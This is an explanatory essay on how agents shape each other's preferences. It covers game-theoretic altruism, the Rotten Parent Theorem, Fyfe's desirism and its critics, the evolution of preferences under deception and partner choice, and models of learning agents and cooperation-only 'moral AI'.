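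The result also depends on what desires they can give each other. With a weight of 0.8, he wants to shape her in return, but with any weight above 1.5 he would rather let her play, even if shaping were free. For example, with a weight of 2 he would value mutual quiet at 9 and being the only quiet one at 10. So if she goes first and can choose how altruistic to make him, she has a reason to choose 2 and get 5 rather than choose 0.8 and get 3. She could also get 5 by combining a weight of 0.8 with a strong aversion to interfering with other people's desires. The neighbours cooperate in the original version partly because a weight of 0.8 is the only desire they can give each other.

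### Unequal power

If only the woman can shape, she gets 5 and the man gets 0. Without any shaping they would have got 1 each, so he is materially worse off. But once she has shaped him, he prefers this outcome. He values her playing while he keeps quiet at 4, and both of them playing at only 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. Even so, if he had known beforehand what she was going to do, he would have had a reason to resist.

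Agents often differ in how much they can change each other's desires. A cult leader, for example, can usually change a recruit's desires far more than the recruit can change the leader's. Suppose that shaping is free, both agents try it, the woman always succeeds, and the man succeeds with probability *b*. She always makes him altruistic, so he always keeps quiet. He gets 3 if his own attempt works and 0 if it fails, so his expected payoff is 3*b*, and he is worse off on average than with no shaping if *b* is below 1/3. Her expected payoff is 5 − 2*b*, so she does better the less likely he is to succeed.

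The key factor here is the difference in power, not simply the chance that his attempts fail. If they each succeed with the same probability *p*, independently of each other, each can expect 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is more than 1 for every *p* above zero. With *p* = 0.5, each can expect 2.25, though he still has a one in four chance of being the only one to become altruistic, in which case he gets nothing.

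It also takes less altruism to exploit someone than to get two people to cooperate. If he expects her to play, he will keep quiet with any weight above 1/4, but they are both sure to keep quiet only if each has a weight above 2/3. So if a little kindness gave him a weight of 0.3, she could take full advantage of him by playing.

However, this depends on the payoffs. In Hashidate's example with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −2, someone with a weight of 0.8 cooperates only if the other is likely enough to cooperate too. If she alone could shape, making him altruistic would neither help her nor hurt him, because she would still play, and he would expect this and play as well. If each made the other altruistic, both could get 1 instead of 0, but only if they also trusted each other.

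### When one-sided shaping helps both

One agent can sometimes shape another's preferences, without being shaped in return, and leave both better off. The economists Becker, Murphy and Spenkuch (2011), in *Good Samaritans, Rotten Parent Theorem, Old Age, and Investment in Human Capital*, apply this idea to parents who want their children to support them in old age.

In their model, parents can put money into savings or into a child's education. Education often brings the higher return, but the child receives it, as higher earnings. The child can't make a binding promise to pay the parents back, and the parents can't recover the money by leaving a negative inheritance. So parents who don't care much about their child, and don't plan to leave an inheritance, will spend less on education than would be best for the family. They can also spend money on making the child want to support them, but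 they have a reason to do this only if each pound brings in more support than it would have earned in savings. Parents who will leave an inheritance have no such reason in this model.

For example, suppose a mother has £10,000. In savings it would grow to £15,000 by the time she retires, but if she spent it on her daughter's education, her daughter would earn £30,000 more. If the daughter has no wish to support her, a selfish mother keeps the money in savings. But suppose the mother has already spent £2,000, which would otherwise have grown to £3,000, on raising her daughter to want to support her, and the daughter will give her £20,000 of the extra earnings. The mother then pays for the education and, after subtracting the £3,000, ends up with £17,000 instead of £15,000. The daughter keeps £10,000 that she would not otherwise have had.

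The trumpeter does best by taking advantage of the man's altruism, while this mother does best by making her daughter richer. Becker and colleagues explain this difference by the order of moves. The mother has to invest first, and the daughter has the "last word" because she decides how much to give back. Their Rotten Parent Theorem is that if children are altruistic, even selfish parents will invest the right amount in the children's education.

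The daughter doesn't always gain. If her mother brought her up to hand over the whole £30,000, her education would leave her no better off. Parents who expect support may also spend freely in middle age and save little, leaving their children to make up the difference. *The Manipulation of Children's Preferences, Old-Age Support* (Becker, Murphy and Spenkuch, 2016) concludes only that the manipulation "may end up helping children and parents". *Old-Age Income Support, Human Capital Investment, and Efficiency* (Kumar, 2019) finds that support from children can also lead parents to invest too much in them.

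The evidence from actual families is thin. Becker and colleagues analysed 25,129 observations from a survey of older Americans, about 4% of whom had received more than $500 from their children in the previous two years. Parents who had helped pay for college were 1.8 percentage points less likely to have received such a sum. After the economists adjusted for the parents' wealth, background and expected bequests, these parents were 1.3 points more likely to have received it. This fits the model, but the sign of the effect depends on the adjustments, and the survey doesn't show whether any parents had changed what their children wanted. Some children may have thought they owed their parents the money.

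## Can praise and blame make the argument a theory of morality?

A mother who raises her daughter to support her shapes one person for her own benefit. Fyfe's moral theory concerns a society in which everyone can shape everyone else and people with different aims often have reason to promote the same desires.

### From two agents to a society

In *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts*, Fyfe extends the argument about Albert and Kate to praise and blame. Praise and reward can strengthen desires, and condemnation and punishment can strengthen aversions, so anyone with a reason to give others a desire also has a reason to praise people who show it and condemn people who don't.

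Suppose a nurse wants to know which drugs her patient is allergic to, a baker wants to know whether the flour is fresh, and a burglar wants to know from his accomplice whether the owners are away. All three do worse if people lie to them, so each has a reason to make others averse to lying. Fyfe thinks that nearly everyone has many strong reasons to promote aversions to lying, killing, breaking promises and taking other people's property, as well as a desire to help people in need. These are reasons to change *other* people. The burglar would do best if everyone were honest except him. But the nurse and the baker have reason to make him honest too, so they put pressure on him even if he has no reason of his own to become honest.

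For Fyfe, a good desire is one that people generally have reason to promote. *Answering the Theist's Moral Question* (Fyfe, 2009) describes "virtue" as a flag for such desires and "vice" as a flag for those that people have reason to inhibit. Calling a man a liar both describes and condemns him, so ordinary moral talk already does some of the work of shaping desires. Fixed desires fall outside morality because praise and blame can't affect them. If a parent's genes compelled him to die for his child, Fyfe says, he would deserve no more praise than someone who fell off a building and happened to land on the child's attacker. Fyfe says that a population of animals or robots could also shape one another's desires in this way, provided that those desires were malleable.

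Fyfe thinks which desires are good is a question of fact, and he allows that his own list may be wrong. Followers of Ayn Rand, for example, may turn out to be right that people have more reason to promote selfishness than concern for others. Whether condemnation works is also a question of fact. One reader, Jon Newman, pointed out that people often become more stubborn when condemned. Martin Freedman, a defender of the theory who also writes as faithlessgod, replied that desirism is about what to praise and blame, and that the methods are a matter for psychology, economics and other fields. This division of labour is reasonable, but it weakens the link between the two halves of Fyfe's argument. If condemning a liar only makes him more stubborn, the nurse's reason to make him honest isn't a reason to condemn him.

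### Good desires and right acts

Fyfe defines a right act as the one a person with good desires would perform. The agent need not have good desires. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because he fears inspectors still does the right thing. The definition also helps explain excuses. If a man takes a stranger's umbrella because he thinks it is his own, he hasn't shown that he lacks an aversion to taking other people's property, so there is no bad desire for blame to correct.

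This is different from saying that people should always do whatever fulfils the most and strongest desires, which would be a form of act utilitarianism. Fyfe (2010), in *Objections Considered*, says critics often confuse the two theories. He thinks no real creature could always act as this form of act utilitarianism requires. Since people can't be obliged to do the impossible, he concludes that they have no obligation to act that way.

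Suppose a man has promised to pay Mary £100, but a stranger would get slightly more use out of the money. If he had to maximise desire fulfilment with each act, he would have to give it to the stranger. But people rely on promises, so they generally have reason to promote an aversion to breaking them, and a man with this aversion would pay Mary. The exact content of the desire matters, as it did with Alph's desire that "I am gathering stones". Fyfe thinks people have reason to promote the desire "that I keep my promises" rather than the desire "that promises be kept". The second would give everyone in town a reason to make sure that Mary got her money, and he thinks it would be impractical to condemn everybody for every broken promise.

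Some critics think the two theories are the same. In *Preference Satisfaction versus Desire Fulfilment* (2008), a forum thread that Freedman started under the name faithlessgod, a user called DanielLC offered a proof. He said that the best set of desires is the one that results in the most desire fulfilment, and that the right act is the one that a person with those desires would perform. He concluded that the right act must be the one that results in the most desire fulfilment.

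DanielLC recognised that the proof works only if we judge desires by their results in one person's particular circumstances. The theories differ if we ask instead what would tend to happen if everyone had a desire. But then he couldn't see why his own preferences should depend on what would happen if other people shared them. Fyfe's account suggests an answer. The nurse is trying to influence many people, in many situations she can't foresee, and she can't easily give them an aversion to lying that disappears whenever a lie would do good.

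The proof has another gap, even if we consider only one person. It assumes that desires produce results only through the acts they lead to. *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams 1976) shows this is false with the example of Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres. Jack planned to stay for the morning, but he is so excited that he stays all day. He will miss his dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and struggle to find a bed. He is now looking at carvings on the choir screen that he doesn't much enjoy and won't remember well, and he would be happier overall if he left. But if he had cared enough about maximising happiness to leave, he would have enjoyed the whole visit much less. So Jack's motives may be the most useful he could have, even though they lead him to do several things that aren't the most useful.

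### Older and academic relatives

In Adams's motive utilitarianism, one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it is more useful. Like Fyfe's theory, it judges desires by their effects, though Adams measures usefulness by human happiness rather than by desire fulfilment. The bigger difference is that Adams asks which motives people ought to have, whereas Fyfe asks which desires people have reason to promote. Adams imagines Martha, who always tries to do the most useful thing. She realises that she and her friends would be happier if she had some absorbing interests, but she tries and fails to acquire them. Mary has always had such interests. A motive utilitarian has a reason to say that Martha has lived less well than Mary, although Martha could not have acted any better. Fyfe would see no point in condemning Martha's desires if nothing can change them.

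Adams says that a theory which judges motives by the usefulness of teaching them isn't motive utilitarianism, because it judges systems of moral education instead. Fyfe's theory is closer to this kind. His definition of a right act also resembles what Adams calls conscience utilitarianism, on which we have a duty to do an act if and only if the most useful kind of conscience we could have would demand it. Such a conscience would not make Jack leave the choir screen, but it would stop him stealing from a shop, even when the theft would do very little harm. Adams doubts that any purely utilitarian theory of the worth of motives is correct.

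The idea that blame is justified by its effects is older still. Adams reads the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick as holding that we should praise good actions and blame bad ones only to the extent that this is useful. Bernard Williams thought that utilitarians would have little use for self-blame. Adams replies that self-blame may act as a "self-administered negative reinforcement" and improve a person's future behaviour.

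Economists have used similar ideas. In Becker and colleagues' model, the daughter's desire to support her mother replaces a binding promise. The social scientists Silverstein, Conroy and Gans use the term "moral capital" for the stock of internalised norms that oblige children to care for their older parents. A daughter who has absorbed these norms may well feel guilty if she refuses to help. An outsider who tried to use guilt for everyone's benefit, rather than the mother's, would instead have to decide when it is worth teaching people to feel guilty.

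In *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (2007) model how guilt and feelings of virtue should be used so that society as a whole does as well as possible. Guilt discourages an act by making a person worse off, while a feeling of virtue encourages one by making a person better off. Instilling either feeling takes resources. They conclude that the feelings should serve mainly to control externalities, which are effects of an act on people other than the agent. They also find that guilt works best when it can deter most of the harmful acts, and virtue works best when only a few people can be moved to behave well.

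If guilt stops 95 out of 100 villagers from dropping litter, only the other five suffer from it. But if only two of the 100 would ever run into a burning house to save a stranger, teaching everyone to feel guilty about staying outside would make up to 98 people miserable without saving anyone else. In that case, it is better to teach them to feel proud of going in.

Kaplow and Shavell's model shows how costs affect which feelings are worth teaching, but it starts from the aim of maximising social welfare. Fyfe starts from people who each have their own aims, and most of the objections to his moral theory arise from this difference.

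### Does the theory contain an "ought"?

Suppose Donald has no aversion to lying. People generally have reason to give him one, and Fyfe infers that it is wrong for Donald to lie. But it doesn't follow that Donald has any reason to stop lying. In the comments on *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts*, Eli Horowitz used a basketball example to argue that facts of this kind don't establish what anyone ought to do. Horowitz defined a normative reason as one that would move anybody who knew enough about morality and wanted to be moral, and Fyfe replied that nobody has ever acted on one.

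Fyfe uses "ought" in more than one sense. What Donald practically ought to do depends on all of his own desires, while what he morally ought to do depends on the desires of someone who has good desires and no bad ones. So Donald can agree that he morally ought not to lie, yet keep lying without making a mistake. Horowitz wanted more than this from a theory of morality. Fyfe replied that Horowitz was free not to call it one, just as people can define "planet" to include or exclude Pluto, but that the choice of name wouldn't change which desires people have reason to promote.

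Ventham (2023), in *Morality without Categoricity*, tries to keep more of what Horowitz wanted, while accepting that what we ought to do depends on our desires. She describes Bren, who wants to help others and knows that she should go to a protest for a good cause, but it is raining and her cat is asleep on her lap. Bren can't get rid of her desire to help just because it has become inconvenient, so if she stays at home she may have to persuade herself that one more protester would have made no difference. Ventham concludes that morality can have authority over people like Bren, because they can't escape it any more than they can escape their own desires. She also argues that there can be an objective moral standard that doesn't give everybody reasons, much as a country's laws don't apply to foreigners living elsewhere.

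On Ventham's view, people without the right desires have no moral obligations, though we can still criticise them in other ways. On Fyfe's view, Donald does wrong whether or not he cares about honesty. But if honesty would serve none of Donald's desires, neither Ventham nor Fyfe can offer an argument that would give him a reason not to lie. Condemnation is meant to give him a desire that he lacks, not to supply such a reason. So Horowitz's objection succeeds if morality has to give everybody reasons regardless of what they want, but Fyfe never claims that it does.

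In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, who was then developing the theory with Fyfe, said that he preferred to avoid moral terms altogether and talk about reasons, motives and utility functions. He was answering a question about what desirism implied for "Friendly AI", meaning artificial intelligence designed to be safe and beneficial. He said the theory was meant to explain human moral concepts such as negligence and excuse. Its foundations, which he said were not unique to it, might have implications for AI, but these might have little in common with what Fyfe usually discussed. He said he didn't know what his own views implied and was still catching up with the literature.

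### Weighing desires

Fyfe says that people have "many and strong" reasons to promote certain desires, which suggests that he can count these reasons and compare their strength. A commenter, Matthew Fuller, asked how anyone could do this when few people really know what they want or what the further effects will be. Fyfe answered that a rough estimate is enough, just as he could estimate the total in a few dozen bank accounts by glancing at the balances and adding up the largest. He also explained that a desire's strength is its motivational force, so a strong desire can override several weak ones.

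Desires are harder to add up than bank balances in the same currency, because motivational force lets us compare desires within one person but not between people. Suppose a woman would pay up to £50 for a quiet night and her neighbour would pay up to £50 to play his drums. We then know how each of them ranks the night against the money, but not whose desire is stronger, because £50 may matter more to her than to him. Freedman, in the forum thread, denies that there is any total to maximise, because utility is "plural, incommensurate and indeterminate". If he is right, Fyfe can't estimate the total even roughly.

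A nurse, a baker and a burglar all have reason to make others honest, so Fyfe doesn't have to decide whose reason is strongest. He does have to compare reasons when people have reason to promote opposing desires, as when farmers want their neighbours to value cheap food and conservationists want them to value wild land. Fuller asked Fyfe to apply the theory to disputes such as abortion, the death penalty and the tax code. Fyfe pointed him to the nearly 2,000 essays on his own blog, which cover many such subjects, but to take a side in any of these disputes, Fyfe must still compare the reasons on both sides.

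### A majority with cruel desires

Suppose 1,000 sadists all want to see a certain child tortured. DanielLC asked why, on Fyfe's theory, we should weaken the sadists' desire rather than the child's aversion to torture. If one sadist tortures the child, he fulfils his own desire and those of the other 999, and thwarts only the child's.

Freedman replied by setting the numbers aside and imagining one sadist and one victim. If the sadist had no desire to torture, nobody's desires would be thwarted. As long as he has that desire, either it or the victim's desire must be thwarted. The victim's aversion to pain doesn't thwart anyone's desires by itself. Praise and blame can't usually remove that aversion, and if they could, the sadist would still be disappointed, because he wants his victim to suffer.

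These replies give good reasons for regarding the sadist's desire as the source of the conflict. But it isn't clear that Fyfe can ignore how many sadists there are, since he defines good desires by the reasons people generally have. Another user suggested that none of the sadists would want to be tortured, so they all have reason to support a general rule against it. Freedman saw that this might fail, because the sadists could protect one another from torture while allowing it for a group they despised.

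A reader called Kip made this problem harder to avoid by imagining a powerful Group A that gains nothing by considering the desires of Group B, which has no influence over it. In *Why consider others when you don't need to?* (2010), Freedman replied that the rest of the world would condemn Group A, whatever moral theory they held, and could refuse to trade with it. Kip then specified that there were no other groups. Freedman conceded that nothing would change in that case, but said this was a limitation of morality in general rather than of desirism. He added that everyone is powerless at some time, when young, old or ill, so everyone has a reason to promote concern for the powerless. This is a good reply if members of Group A might one day be in Group B's position. But if the groups differ in something permanent, such as species, Group A can promote concern for its own sick and elderly and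 still ignore Group B.

The disagreement arises because Fyfe treats two descriptions of good desires as equivalent. He says they are desires that people generally have reason to promote, and also desires that tend to fulfil other desires, no matter whose. The two descriptions lead to the same conclusion about lying, but to different conclusions in Kip's case. A desire to exploit Group B thwarts many desires, so it is bad if everyone's desires count, but the members of Group A have reason to promote it in one another. The argument about Albert and Kate supports only the first description, because it shows that each agent has reason to serve their own desires. To reach the second, Fyfe has to decide to count everyone's desires, and according to Kip, Fyfe admitted that this was a stipulation.

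In *Objections Considered*, Fyfe argues that a critic who calls an unwelcome implication of his theory false must believe in some reason for action other than desires. If his theory really did have that implication, he would rather accept it than believe in such a reason. This is consistent, but it means that his theory can't guarantee that cruelty is always wrong. If "good" means what people generally have reason to promote, then what is good depends on who can influence whom.

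### Who pays for blame?

Changing someone's desires may not be worth anyone's while, even when everybody would benefit. Suppose a plumber in a town of 500 households lies about which repairs his customers need. Over the rest of his career, his lies will cost each household £4 on average, or £2,000 in total. One customer could shame him into becoming honest, but it would take her several evenings of unpleasant argument, which she would pay £60 to avoid.

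| | If she shames him | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Her own gain | £4 − £60 = −£56 | £0 |
| Everyone else's gain | 499 × £4 = £1,996 | £0 |
| Total | £1,940 | £0 |

Each household has a reason to make the plumber honest, but would do better if somebody else did it. If 16 households shared the job equally, it would cost each of them £3.75 and they would all gain, but each would still prefer to leave it to the others. The neighbours with the trumpet and the drums didn't have this problem, because whichever of them changed what the other wanted got the whole benefit of the other's quiet nights.

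There are several ways round the problem. Blaming someone is often much easier than this. If a cold look were enough, and giving it embarrassed the customer as much as losing £1 would, she would be £3 better off. Some people also have more at stake than others. The plumber's business partner might lose £200 when customers found out, so he would have a reason to spend £60 on making the plumber honest. Families, colleagues and close friends are in this position most often, and they may also have the most influence.

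People can also praise those who do the blaming. If 40 neighbours thank the customer and she values each person's thanks at £1.50, she gains £60 from the thanks and £4 from the plumber's honesty, which is more than the £60 that blaming him costs her. Thanking her takes little effort, but each neighbour could still leave it to the others, so the original problem returns on a smaller scale. The problem disappears if people want to stand up to liars for its own sake. By Fyfe's argument, people generally have a reason to promote this desire too, although somebody then has to take the trouble to do so.

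A planner with the aim that Kaplow and Shavell assume would compare the £60 with the £2,000 and have the plumber shamed, but Fyfe's townspeople each compare the £60 with £4. So nearly everyone can have a reason to promote honesty without anyone having *most* reason to do it. Similarly, strangers get much of the benefit of a child's honesty, whereas parents get the benefit of a child's willingness to support them. Parents who care only about themselves therefore have more reason to teach filial duty than honesty towards strangers, even if teaching honesty would do more good.

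## Can changing one's own preferences do the same work?

A customer who shames a dishonest plumber bears the whole burden herself but shares the benefit with the rest of the town. A plumber who changes his own desires may keep more of the benefit. If his customers know that he hates cheating, they will recommend him to friends and let him work while they are out. More generally, agents can sometimes gain by changing their own desires, because other people respond to what they think those agents want.

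The woman with the trumpet had no reason to become altruistic on her own, but she might have had one if the man had kept quiet only for neighbours who cared about his sleep.

### Choosing a conscience

In 1987, the economist Robert Frank asked whether a self-interested person who could choose their own preferences would choose to have a conscience. As Ao and Wu (2026) summarise his answer in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, a conscience can act as a commitment, because people can trust someone who would feel too guilty to cheat even when nobody could catch them. But people need some way to tell who has a conscience, and Frank recognised that selfish people would imitate the signs.

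People can't choose their preferences at will, so Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) considered how selection might shape them instead. In their "indirect evolutionary approach", agents act on their preferences, which may differ from their material payoffs, and the material payoffs then determine which preferences become more common. For example, a woman may keep quiet at night because she loves silence, but whether her taste spreads depends on how well she does materially.

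Preferences can spread through genes or imitation. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, describe newcomers who each copy a "mentor" and are more likely to choose a successful one. A preference is stable if, once nearly everyone has it, a few people with a different preference can't do better.

### Agents that want to match

Suppose some members of a large population, called matchers, want only to make the same choice as their partner. Everyone else is selfish. Members are paired at random, and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

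If everyone can see what their partner wants, a matcher who meets a selfish agent expects defection and so defects too. When two matchers meet, both cooperating and both defecting are equilibria, so they can earn 3 each if each expects the other to cooperate. If preferences are hidden, a matcher who expects cooperation will mistakenly cooperate with a selfish partner.

| | Meets a matcher | Meets a selfish agent |
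|---|---|---|
| **Matcher, preferences visible** | 3 | 1 |
| **Selfish agent, preferences visible** | 1 | 1 |
| **Matcher, preferences hidden** | 3 | 0 |
| **Selfish agent, preferences hidden** | 5 | 1 |

When preferences are visible and a share *m* of the population are matchers, matchers earn 1 + 2*m* on average and selfish agents earn 1, so matchers become more common. They succeed because their cooperation is conditional, whereas an agent with an altruism weight of 0.8 would cooperate with selfish partners too.

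When preferences are hidden, a matcher cooperates only if she thinks her partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If 90% of the population are matchers, the matchers all cooperate and earn 2.7 on average, while selfish agents earn 4.6. Selfish agents therefore become more common until matchers are no longer a majority. The remaining matchers still want to match, but they now defect too, so everyone earns 1 and nobody can tell matchers from selfish agents by their behaviour.

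### Recognising a partner

People can usually tell some of what others want, but not all of it. The economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) modelled this by supposing that each agent sees a partner's preferences with probability *p*, and otherwise knows only how common each preference is. Wang and Wu (2026) summarise their results in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*. Only efficient outcomes can survive when everyone sees everyone's preferences, which in this prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation, while self-interested behaviour is robust when nobody sees them. Much the same holds when *p* is close to one or zero, respectively.

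For values of *p* in between, the payoffs above show roughly how often people need to see what their partners want. Suppose nearly everyone is a matcher and cooperates with any partner they can't read. A selfish newcomer gets 1 if her partner sees what she wants and 5 if not, so her expected payoff is 5 − 4*p*. This is less than the matchers' 3 only if *p* is above one half.

A population of defectors is easier to upset. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, mention a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable if there is any chance at all of seeing a partner's preferences. To see how this could happen, suppose that a few newcomers cooperate when they recognise one of their own and defect otherwise. Against the selfish majority they get 1, like everyone else. When two newcomers meet, they get 3 each if both recognise the other and 1 each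 if neither does. If only one does, that one gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each can therefore expect

3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²,

which is more than 1 for every *p* above zero. Economists call this kind of argument a "secret handshake". Selfish agents can't exploit the newcomers, who defect when in doubt. But for the same reason the newcomers often fail to cooperate with each other, and with *p* = 0.1 they earn only 1.29 when they meet.

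These theoretical results show how much depends on people's ability to read each other, but not how good people are at it.

### Faking a preference

A selfish agent would do better still if she could make others believe that she was a matcher. Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. In their model, each person has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and a higher level subtracts more from the person's payoff. A person has some chance of deceiving any partner at a lower level, and a deceived partner expects whatever the deceiver wants him to expect. If neither partner is deceived, each sees the other's preferences.

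Heller and Mohlin prove that in almost all games, a population can be stable only if everyone plays efficiently. They also show that, if players have some way to punish a partner, an efficient outcome is stable when the gain from deviating is smaller than the "effective cost of deception". This is the smallest value obtained by dividing each level's cost by the probability that someone at that level deceives someone at the lowest level.

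In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who defects against a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose there is only one higher level, which costs 0.5 and gives a 20% chance of deceiving an ordinary person. A deceiver would gain 0.4 on average, which is less than the 0.5 cost, so cooperation is stable. Equivalently, the effective cost is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which is more than the gain of 2. If the chance of success were 40%, the effective cost would be only 1.25, and deception would be worthwhile. In Heller and Mohlin's model, no population would then be stable, including one in which everyone defects.

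The model probably makes cooperation look safer than it is. It assumes that equally sophisticated people always see each other's preferences, so a swindler who is no cleverer than his victims can never fool them. Heller and Mohlin stress how much depends on what people see when nobody is deceived.

### Who meets whom

Cooperation can survive even when preferences are hidden, if similar people tend to meet (assortative matching). Suppose each agent meets someone of their own type with probability *r*, and otherwise a random member of the population. A rare defector among cooperators expects a payoff of *r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r*, which is less than the cooperators' 3 if *r* is above 1/2. A rare cooperator among defectors expects 3*r*, which is more than the defectors' 1 if *r* is above 1/3.

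Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) worked out which preferences succeed under these conditions. They called an agent with such preferences *homo moralis*. She values an action partly by what she will get from it and partly by what she would get if her partner did the same. According to Wang and Wu's summary, such preferences succeed when the weight she puts on the second part equals the degree of assortative matching.

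The prisoner's dilemma shows why. If the weight is *w* and her partner cooperates, she values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − *w*) + *w* = 5 − 4*w*, so she cooperates if *w* is above 1/2. If her partner defects, she values cooperating at 3*w* and defecting at 1, so she cooperates if *w* is above 1/3. These are the same thresholds as before. When *w* = *r*, she prefers to cooperate with a defector exactly when rare cooperators would do better than defectors, and with a cooperator exactly when rare defectors would do worse than cooperators.

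Alger and Weibull treat *r* as given, but people often choose their partners. In Wang and Wu's model, two people will leave their partners if both would prefer to be together. Selfish agents can do badly because they may be unable to sustain efficient play. Agents who care only about a pair's total payoff can also do badly. Such an agent doesn't mind whether she or her flatmate cleans the bathroom, so a selfish flatmate can leave it to her every week.

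An agent with an altruism weight between 0 and 1 in effect cares about a mixture of her own payoff and the total. Wang and Wu report that every such mixture is at a disadvantage in some game. So although a weight above 2/3 is enough for the neighbours to cooperate, no single weight would serve an agent well in every game.

Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that do better. A "morally constrained selfish" agent cares first about playing efficiently and then about her own payoff, so she will leave a flatmate who never cleans for one who takes turns. A "parochial efficient" agent wants the highest total payoff when she deals with her own type, and gets nothing she values from dealing with other types.

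When preferences are hidden, only the parochial preference is sure to withstand competition from others. A morally constrained selfish agent who leaves a bad partner may end up with a worse one who only seemed to share her preferences. A parochial agent stuck with an outsider has nothing to lose, so she is willing to risk switching. The result assumes that people can find new partners without difficulty. It also gives little support to the hope that selection will favour general benevolence, since parochial agents are as indifferent to outsiders as the powerful group in Kip's objection to Fyfe.

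### Giving a learner another objective

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its objective directly. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) compared two objectives for programs that learn to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A selfish learner tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. When the two players earn similar amounts, the other learner mostly keeps changes that raise their total payoff. When one player earns much more, it mostly keeps changes that narrow the gap.

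In a game where cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the other's by 2, only about 6% of runs with two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation. When McAvoy and colleagues gave one of the two learners the other objective, most pairs ended up cooperating. This learner sometimes cooperates even when both have been defecting, which lowers its payoff at first. But it tends to learn a strategy that makes cooperation profitable for its selfish partner. The partner doesn't need to see the learner's objective, because it can respond to the learner's behaviour over many rounds.

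McAvoy and colleagues also let the objectives compete. If agents changed their objectives much less often than their strategies, selfish learners regularly lost ground to learners with other objectives. If they changed both at a similar rate, selfish learning won, because an unselfish objective takes time to benefit the agent who holds it.

### Misleading one's own agent

A person can also give an agent a false account of what she wants. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, consider people who use learning programs to act for them, such as advertisers whose software bids in online auctions. Each user tells her program what outcomes are worth to her, and the programs then play against each other repeatedly. The programs use regret-minimising algorithms, so over time each does about as well as the best single action would have done against what the others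 did.

A user may do better by lying to her own program, because what she tells it affects how it plays, which affects what the other programs learn to do. Kolumbus and Nisan illustrate this with two firms that each decide how much to produce. Suppose the firms make mugs, which cost 50p each to make and sell for £1 less 1p for every 10,000 mugs the two firms make between them.

| Cost each firm reports | Mugs made | Price | Actual profit |
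|---|---|---|---|
| 50p and 50p | 166,667 each | 66.7p | £27,778 each |
| 37.5p and 50p | 250,000 and 125,000 | 62.5p | £31,250 and £15,625 |
| 40p and 40p | 200,000 each | 60p | £20,000 each |

If one firm tells its program that a mug costs only 37.5p, the program makes more mugs than it should. The other firm's program responds by making fewer, so the first firm comes out ahead. It gains because its program has a stronger preference for selling mugs than the firm does. But the other firm can do the same. In the equilibrium between the firms, both report a cost of 40p and earn less than if they had told the truth.

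Misreporting can also leave both users better off than honesty would, as in another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples. They prove that a user with a dominant strategy has an incentive to misreport whenever she would do better by committing to an action first and letting the other player respond, as long as she has enough freedom in what she can report.

### An AI that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu ask what would happen if people could use an AI agent that was unable to defect. In their model, some people are selfish and others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit from mutual cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extra benefit of 3, a conditional cooperator values mutual cooperation at 6. She will cooperate if she thinks her partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences, so if conditional cooperators make up less than half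 the population, everyone defects and earns 1.

Now each person chooses between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained one. Everyone can see which AI their partner has. A conditional cooperator who meets someone with a moral AI knows that her partner will cooperate, so she cooperates too. This also solves the problem of mimics, because a selfish person who uses a moral AI has to cooperate.

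Let *x* be the share of conditional cooperators. If nobody has a moral AI yet, a conditional cooperator who gets one gains 6 − 1 = 5 when she meets another conditional cooperator, and loses 1 when she meets a selfish person. The AI is worth having if 5*x* > 1 − *x*, which means *x* > 1/6. So when *x* is between 1/6 and 1/2, moral AI makes cooperation possible where there would otherwise be none.

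But selfish people benefit more. If *x* is 0.4, Ao and Wu's formula implies that 70% of conditional cooperators, or 28% of the population, use a moral AI. Selfish people keep an unconstrained AI, earn 5 from these users and 1 from everyone else, and average 2.12. Conditional cooperators average about 1.31 in material terms. Both groups earn more than they would without moral AI, but if people tend to take on the preferences of those who earn more, conditional cooperators become rarer. Once their share falls to 1/6, nobody wants a moral AI and everyone defects again. Without moral AI, their share would have stayed at 0.4, because both groups would have kept earning 1.

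Ao and Wu also try out some changes to these assumptions:

- If people see a partner's AI only 80% of the time, demand disappears sooner, at a share of about 0.21, and more conditional cooperators remain.
- If a moral AI fails to bind its user 10% of the time, demand lasts until the share is about 0.16. The user still gets her partner's trust and can sometimes take advantage of it.
- If people can refuse to deal with a partner after seeing the partner's AI, there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses a moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone then earns 3, and conditional cooperators don't decline. But selfish people still do better in some other equilibria.

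The model has not been compared with any data, and it assumes that preferences follow material success, an effect that may be slow or weak in real societies. The decline also depends on the moral AI cooperating with everyone, even people who are certain to defect, as the altruist with a weight of 0.8 does. An AI that cooperated only with partners who were sure to cooperate would not expose its user to defectors.

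### Exchanging rewards

Selfish agents can also agree to share their rewards. In a reward exchange, each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With two agents, each ends up with *s* times its own reward plus (1 − *s*) times the other's.

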